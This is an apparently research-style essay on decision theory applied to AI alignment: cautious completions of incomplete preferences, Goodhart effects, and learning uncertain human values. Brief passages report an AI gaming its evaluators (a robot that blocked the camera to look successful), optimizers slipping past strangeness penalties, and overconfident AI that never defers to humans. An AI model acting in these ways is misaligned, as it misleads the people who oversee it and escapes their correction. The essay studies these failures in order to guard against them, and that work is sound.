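Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires her to rank one option at least as high as another in her choices if she can justify doing so. Caution requires her to rank a sure option at least as high as an uncertain one in her choices if she can't justify ranking the uncertain one at least as high as the sure one. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some standard conditions on each ranking, both requirements hold if and only if she chooses by maxmin, using the same set of probabilities she uses to justify her comparisons.

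Ellsberg's urn, where the bet on black pays between $20 and $40 on average, shows why. If she valued that bet at $22, she would choose it over a sure $21, even though she can't justify that choice because the bet may be worth only $20. This would violate caution. If she valued it at $18, she would choose a sure $19 over a bet worth at least $20 under every distribution she considers, which would violate consistency. The only value left is $20, the lowest in the range.

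The theorem doesn't yet cover strange worlds. It assumes that she can rank all sure outcomes, so any gaps in her ranking come from her beliefs, not her tastes. A strange world whose facts she knows is a sure outcome, so the theorem assumes she has already ranked it.

### Caution about one's own tastes

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) proves a similar result for gaps in taste. The setting is lotteries over money with known odds, and a person who has several utility functions and doesn't know which to use. In the paper's example, a lottery pays $0 or $10,000 with equal chances, and she thinks it could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her. If she is cautious, she will pay at most $3,500.

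A lottery's certainty equivalent under a utility function is the sure sum with the same expected utility as the lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define a cautious completion as one that ranks a sure sum above any lottery that isn't definitely at least as good. They prove that an incomplete ordering of lotteries that satisfies some standard conditions has exactly one cautious completion. This completion ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent across the set of utility functions.

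Caution lowers the value of lotteries but not of sure sums, which would explain a well-known pattern in people's choices. Of 95 people in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so a person who maximizes the average of a single utility function should choose the same way both times. With two utility functions that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues picked as an illustration, the lowest certainty equivalent of the 80% chance of 4,000 is about 2,904, less than the sure 3,000. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 20% chance of 4,000 is about 535, slightly more than the 530 for the 25% chance of 3,000.

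The same idea may explain why people are reluctant to sell what they own. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) attributes loss aversion and the gap between buying and selling prices to caution combined with uncertainty about which utility to use. The published version (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) presents this as a unified explanation of these effects and the attraction of certainty. On this account, the person in Gal's example who has no clear price for a mug values gaining it at the low end of her range and losing it at the high end. Her apparent dislike of losses would come only from filling a gap in her values cautiously.

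If people already fill gaps this way, an AI system that adopted a cautious completion would be copying them. However, many people in the ambiguity experiments showed no caution, and nobody has shown that the rest would apply their caution to whole societies.

An AI system also can't tell from someone's choices which kind of person it is dealing with. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that someone who completes her ordering cautiously chooses exactly like someone who had a complete ranking with a taste for certainty from the start. A system that watched her turn down a strange world would therefore not know whether she disliked it or was filling a gap in her ranking. It could, however, look for preferences she keeps when both options have the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. Economists often interpret these as the preferences she is confident about.

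### Finding a common scale

We can see how caution applies to whole worlds by returning to the woman who cares about pleasure and achievement and can't decide which deserves a weight of 0.8 and which 0.2. In the table, the first score in each pair comes from the function that favours pleasure, and the second from the one that favours achievement.

| World (pleasure, achievement) | Scores | Lowest | Scores with the second function multiplied by ten | Lowest |
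|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 and 50 | 5 |
| Improvement (6, 6) | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 and 60 | 6 |
| World of pleasure (20, 0) | 16 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 40 | 16 |
| World of achievement (0, 20) | 4 and 16 | 4 | 4 and 160 | 4 |

With the original scores, the cautious rule, maxmin over tastes, ranks the improvement first, whereas equal weighting ranked a strange world first. But maxmin's ranking depends on the units of each function. If the second function is multiplied by ten, maxmin ranks the world of pleasure first.

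Certainty equivalents suggest a fix. For each function, we find the familiar world (n, n) that it ranks equal to the strange one, and use n as the score instead of the function's raw value. The first function ranks the world of pleasure, (20, 0), equal to (16, 16), and the second ranks it equal to (4, 4). Multiplying the second function by ten multiplies its raw values for both (20, 0) and (4, 4), so they remain equal. The lowest score for the world of pleasure is therefore 4 in any units, and the cautious rule again favors the improvement.

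Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contrast their rule with one that Fabio Maccheroni proposed in 2002, which uses the lowest average utility itself. Under Maccheroni's rule, even a sure sum of money can have several values. The present has the same problem in the table, where it scores both 5 and 50 although she has no doubt about it.

Familiar worlds are a less natural standard of measurement than money. If we measured against worlds with three times as much pleasure as achievement, (3n, n), the lowest value would be about 2.9 for the world of pleasure and 2.3 for the improvement, so the cautious choice would be the world of pleasure. Measuring against (n, n) makes sense only if balanced worlds are the ones she knows. The repair removes the arbitrary choice of units, but the designer still has to decide which worlds count as familiar.

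### What caution guarantees

A cautious completion on this scale protects her from the outcome that the gap argument predicts. Since the improvement has a value of 6, any world that the system chooses must have a lowest value of at least 6, so every admissible function ranks that world at least as high as the improvement. The system therefore can't choose a world that her values leave unranked against the improvement, however powerful it is.

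Caution gives a stronger guarantee than simply preferring the familiar. In the earlier example, deducting 12 points for a missing good stopped working once an optimizer could reach worlds with enough pleasure. The guarantee from caution depends on the functions agreeing, so it holds however far the optimizer can go.

Caution also does not keep her in a bad situation. If the present were (3, 3) and no improvement were available, caution would lead her to choose the world of pleasure, whose lowest value is 4. Both functions rank that world above the present, so her values already support the move.

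For the same reason, caution doesn't keep her out of extreme worlds. The world with 40 units of pleasure and no achievement has a lowest value of 8, so if she is cautious, she will choose it over the improvement. Someone horrified by a life without achievement will find this choice unacceptable, but being cautious won't prevent it, because neither function reflects that horror.

The guarantee also weakens if the system can choose at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide between (20, 0) and (0, 20). The average score is 10 on both functions, the same as for (10, 10), so if the scores also describe her attitude to risk, both functions rank the coin toss above the improvement. Yet whichever way the coin lands, she gets a world that her values don't rank above the improvement.

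Gilboa and colleagues explain that, in general, a cautious person may like such a mixture because mixing two uncertain options can cancel the uncertainty. That makes sense when she doesn't know which colour of ball will win, but it is less comforting when she doesn't know which good matters more and will have to live without one of them. A designer could require every possible result of a gamble to pass the cautious test, but this would also reject ordinary gambles that the cautious person would gladly accept.

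### When her values already mark strangeness down

Now suppose she dislikes lopsided worlds, so both functions subtract the difference between pleasure and achievement. The scores of the present and the improvement don't change. The world of pleasure loses 20 points on each function, so its scores fall from 16 and 4 to −4 and −16. The world of achievement now scores −16 and −4. Both worlds are below the present on each function, and (40, 0) scores lower than the world of pleasure on each, at −8 and −32.

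Every completion now ranks the improvement first, including the equal weighting that caused the earlier problem. The coin toss no longer helps either, because it averages −10 on both functions. The two strange worlds with 20 units of one good are still unranked relative to each other.

The size of the deduction is crucial. The next table shows when a world with pleasure but no achievement is unranked against the improvement.

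| Points deducted for each point of difference | Amounts of pleasure that leave the world unranked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 to 30 |
| 0.1 | About 8.6 to 60 |
| 0.5 | Above 20 |
| 1 | None |

A deduction of 0.1 doubles the upper end of the range. With a deduction of 0.5, the range has no upper end, because as pleasure increases, the first function's score keeps rising and the second's keeps falling. Mild or moderate aversion can therefore make her values silent about more of the worlds that a strong optimizer might reach. Only a deduction of at least 0.8 ranks every such world below the improvement. Survey evidence mostly fits a mild deduction, so people's actual dislike of extremes may leave large gaps in their rankings.

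Steiner suggests penalizing something else. In the discussion of *Goodhart*, he considers the extreme values that a model of a person can produce in situations unlike any it was built for. He argues that the person's wish for an AI not to pursue those values is a meta-preference, a preference about how the AI should interpret her other preferences. An AI that learned her meta-preferences well should learn this one too, or at least find it consistent with the ones it started with.

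His proposal counts disagreement between models against a world. In the example, this has much the same effect as penalizing lopsidedness, because the gap between the two scores is always 0.6 times the difference between pleasure and achievement. The two penalties can differ elsewhere. If all her functions approved of the society with merged memories, Steiner's meta-preference wouldn't count against it, however strange it was. Her functions might also disagree about a familiar choice, such as the one between law and music.

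A designer who adds this penalty is making a cautious choice for the person unless she already has the meta-preference, as with Armstrong's default penalty on ambiguous worlds. Steiner also accepts that an AI may need to learn how people want it to model them, with no deeper justification for their wishes. So if a person asks the AI to be cautious about extremes, that is enough reason for it to be cautious.

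### Deducting for doubt

A related rule of thumb in AI alignment is to estimate each plan's average reward and subtract several standard deviations, for example five. The standard deviation measures how far the plausible estimates of the reward lie from their average. The deduction is meant to correct for the optimizer's curse. If someone compares 40 plans of similar quality, the estimate for one of them is likely to be about two standard deviations too high by chance, and that plan will look best. Comparing more plans requires a larger deduction.

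We can apply the rule to the two functions by treating them as equally likely estimates of how good a world is. The world of pleasure then has an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 6. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 4, which is also that world's lowest score, so a mild version of the rule agrees with maxmin in this example. Subtracting five standard deviations gives −20.

But the five-deviation rule also rejects (40, 0), which has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 12, and so scores −40. The improvement still scores 6, because both functions give it that score, yet both rank (40, 0) above it. The rule therefore reverses one of her settled comparisons, so it isn't a completion of her values.

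A defender could answer that the rule is for cases where the AI may be wrong about her values. If both functions came from an imperfect learning process, they might both be wrong about a world far outside the data, and their agreement would be weak evidence. This is a good reason to be wary of (40, 0), but it depends on distrust of the AI's estimates and would no longer apply if those estimates were known to be correct.

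The distinction affects what happens as the AI learns. Evidence can narrow a range of estimates and so reduce the deduction, which gives an AI that follows the rule a reason to investigate promising plans safely. If her values are silent, the two functions aren't estimates of anything, and no evidence about the world will reduce the difference between them.

### Data that hide the gaps

Caution and Steiner's meta-preference both require an AI system to know the range of admissible functions. Preferences are usually collected by making people pick one of two options, even when they can't rank them, which tends to hide this range. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* works out how such choices would look to an AI learning from them.

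In the model, a person with two utility functions combines them using a weight that varies a little each time she chooses. Suppose the woman in the example gives each function a weight of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and must choose between the improvement and a world with 14 units of pleasure and no achievement. That world scores 11.2 on the first function and 2.8 on the second, for an average of 7, one point more than the improvement's. She will choose it whenever the weight on the first function is above about 0.38, which happens about 88% of the time.

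If she chooses between (7, 7) and (6, 6) instead, the averages again differ by one point, but she picks (7, 7) every time because it scores higher on both functions. So her choices vary most where her functions conflict. An AI that assumes she has a single utility function will wrongly interpret this variation as mistakes.

The mistake affects whether the AI stays under her control. In the paper's model, the AI can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the plan or stop it. If the AI thinks she makes mistakes and is certain of its own estimate of what she wants, deferring is never its best option. In 1,000 simulated cases where people made ordinary random errors, an AI that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while versions that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

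Letting people answer that two options are incomparable solves part of the problem. The AI then tries to learn several utility functions, and if the person is rational, no other action is definitely better than deferring to her. But a person who also makes real mistakes can still lose control to an overconfident AI. Learning several functions is also harder than learning one, though the researchers expect the extra uncertainty to make the AI defer more often.

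A cautious completion would require an even more basic change in the data. Forced choices between the improvement and (14, 0) would teach the AI that she usually prefers (14, 0), the world with no achievement. To apply caution and choose the improvement, the AI would need to know that one of her functions gives that world a value of 2.8.

### When every future is strange

A cautious completion works best when a familiar option is available, but a commenter told Steiner that there may not always be one. Suppose the present and the improvement are no longer possible, and the choice is between (20, 0) and a milder strange world, (8, 4). The milder world scores 7.2 and 4.8. A cautious completion ranks it higher because its lowest score is 4.8, compared with 4 for the other world.

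Her values don't support that choice, because one function ranks (20, 0) higher and the other ranks (8, 4) higher. The choice comes from the rule of caution, as the gap argument implies. Applying the rule still involves comparing the two worlds with familiar ones, but the familiar worlds are now only imaginary.

A dislike of lopsidedness does better here. If we deduct one point for each point of difference between the two numbers, (8, 4) scores 3.2 and 0.8, while (20, 0) scores −4 and −16. Her values then definitely favour the milder world, even though neither choice is familiar. They would not settle a choice between (20, 0) and (0, 20).

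Steiner's exchange with commenters also distinguishes two ways a future can be strange. The world changes whether or not anyone optimizes it, and people have to judge each new situation with the values they have. A strong optimizer, however, may pick a strange situation just because a model of someone's values gives it an unusual score. Steiner says he wouldn't trust his own evaluation of a situation chosen to make that evaluation weird, and one commenter agreed that such situations are very problematic. So even if every future is unfamiliar, an AI can avoid searching for the ones where people's judgement is most likely to fail.

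### Finding a way round the penalty

A penalty for strangeness depends on how strangeness is measured, and a strong optimizer may find very strange worlds that receive little penalty. The deduction in the example counts only the difference between pleasure and achievement. A society of merged memories with 7 units of each would lose no points and would rank above the improvement, regardless of how she felt about losing her private thoughts.

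Armstrong examines a similar problem in *All I know is Goodhart*. He supposes that an AI has a proxy for the true value and knows that the two may differ. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out, and the AI maximizes the proxy just as it would if it knew the proxy was correct.

He then adds the fact that maximizing the proxy leads to a worse result than some default policy. Suppose the default scores 5 points on the proxy and the highest-scoring policy scores 20. If the default is better, the proxy must underrate it relative to the other policy by more than 15 points. This rules out many of the possible errors, and the remaining ones no longer cancel out, so the AI will generally stop maximizing the proxy. More powerful AI systems can reach higher proxy scores, which makes the correction larger.

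She can supply that fact only if she is averse to the extreme policy, because values that are silent about it don't rank the default above it. So even a vague dislike of extremes is useful to an AI that has to learn her values.

A commenter objects that the AI will just find a very different policy with a high proxy score, and that knowing one extreme policy is bad is little help in judging another unless the two have something in common. The commenter suggests assuming that the default is better than every policy that scores too well on the proxy, but admits this may be a complicated way of telling the AI to settle for a good enough result. Armstrong replies that knowing one such fact is much better than knowing nothing, and that people know quite a bit more.

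Another commenter doubts that such knowledge would tell the AI when to stop. In the commenter's example, true value is x + 2y, and an AI that knows only about x starts at x = 2 and y = 10, for a value of 22. Resources limit x + y to 20. Raising x to 10 increases true value to 30, but raising x to 20 leaves nothing for y and lowers true value to 20. An AI that avoided extremes so strongly that it stopped at once would miss the early gain, while going even slightly past x = 10 would start to reverse it. To choose the right penalty, the designer has to know roughly where the damage begins.

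People could judge strangeness themselves instead of relying on a formula, but an AI can mislead them too. Steiner mentions an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball. The robot put its hand between the ball and the camera, and the people watching thought it had succeeded. Likewise, a world could look familiar to the people checking it but be strange in a way they hadn't noticed.

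### Missing and outvoted functions

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski doubts that an AI's accounting for its uncertainty about human values is enough to make its optimization safe. If each candidate utility function is slightly wrong, their average is also slightly wrong, and strong optimization may break it too.

He also argues that a correct function may be outweighed in the average. If it has less than half the weight, an optimizer could in principle drive its score as low as possible because the outcome scores so well on the others. In the comments, Demski imagines an AI that gives even odds to wanting paper clips and wanting staples. If an object that works as both is inefficient to make, the AI will gamble on one and ignore the other. Equal weighting similarly led the optimizer in the example to give up achievement or pleasure entirely.

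Armstrong replies that this happens only if true value rises roughly in step with resources. If value falls steeply whenever something important is missing, an optimizer has less reason to sacrifice that thing. This would protect her, but only because her values would then contain a strong dislike of worlds that lack something important. The reply therefore supports the idea that aversion can protect her in a way that averaging can't.

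A cautious completion avoids the problem of outvoting because it doesn't average the functions. It rejects any world that even one function ranks below the improvement, however little weight that function has. But Demski's other worry, that the right function may not be on the AI's list, still applies. Suppose a third admissible function assigns no value to pleasure. It scores (40, 0) at 0, so a cautious completion should reject that world. If the AI has left this function out, it will choose (40, 0) and wrongly conclude that her values support it.

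Armstrong's remedy is to make the set of possible functions so large that it surely contains the right one. For a cautious system, though, each added function could block more actions. If the set includes functions that the person whose values are being modeled would quickly reject, one of them may rank the present above every alternative. Demski finds it more promising to limit optimization itself, for instance with a quantilizer. He likes that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder as the AI becomes more certain about what people want.

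### What caution gives up

Even with the right functions, caution can mean giving up a lot. A world with 29 units of pleasure and no achievement scores 23.2 on one function and 5.8 on the other. If she is cautious, she refuses it because the second function puts it 0.2 points below the improvement, although the first puts it 17.2 points above. Her values don't determine how to compare those two differences, so the refusal isn't a mistake by her ordering, but 17.2 points may be a lot to give up.

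Caution has a much larger downside for a group. If every member contributes a utility function, one person who prefers the present can block a change that everyone else wants. Among billions of people, somebody would object to almost any change. A cautious completion of humanity's values would therefore protect the present unless it used only widely shared values or limited vetoes in some other way. Steiner notes that staying close to familiar conditions is a drawback if people want to make "renovations to the galaxy".

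Gilboa and colleagues accept that their caution condition is extreme. One alternative they mention is to apply maxmin to only some of the probabilities that the evidence allows. We could do the same with tastes. If the rule used only weights on pleasure between 0.35 and 0.65, the world of pleasure would have a lowest value of 7, and it would rank above the improvement under the caution condition. The rule would still respect all her settled comparisons, but the designer would have decided which of her admissible functions to ignore, and the guarantee would cover only the remaining ones.

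Some of the losses from caution may be temporary. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests that an AI should keep every candidate function achievable while it gathers evidence about which is right. Suppose merging memories would leave people with 20 units of pleasure, but nobody knows whether they would have 0 or 8 units of achievement. The world with 8 units of achievement scores 17.6 on one function and 10.4 on the other, so both rank it far above the improvement. A small, reversible trial might show that people would get this world, and a cautious system would then choose it.

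If the trial shows that achievement really does disappear, the scores remain 16 and 4. The AI has learned everything there is to know about the world of pleasure, but her values still don't rank it against the improvement. She may come to care more about one of the two goods after living there, but it would then be unclear whether to trust that change. In the meantime, the AI can keep the improvement and leave the world of pleasure available as an option. Waiting does her little harm if she is comfortable, but more if she is suffering from something that the world of pleasure would cure.
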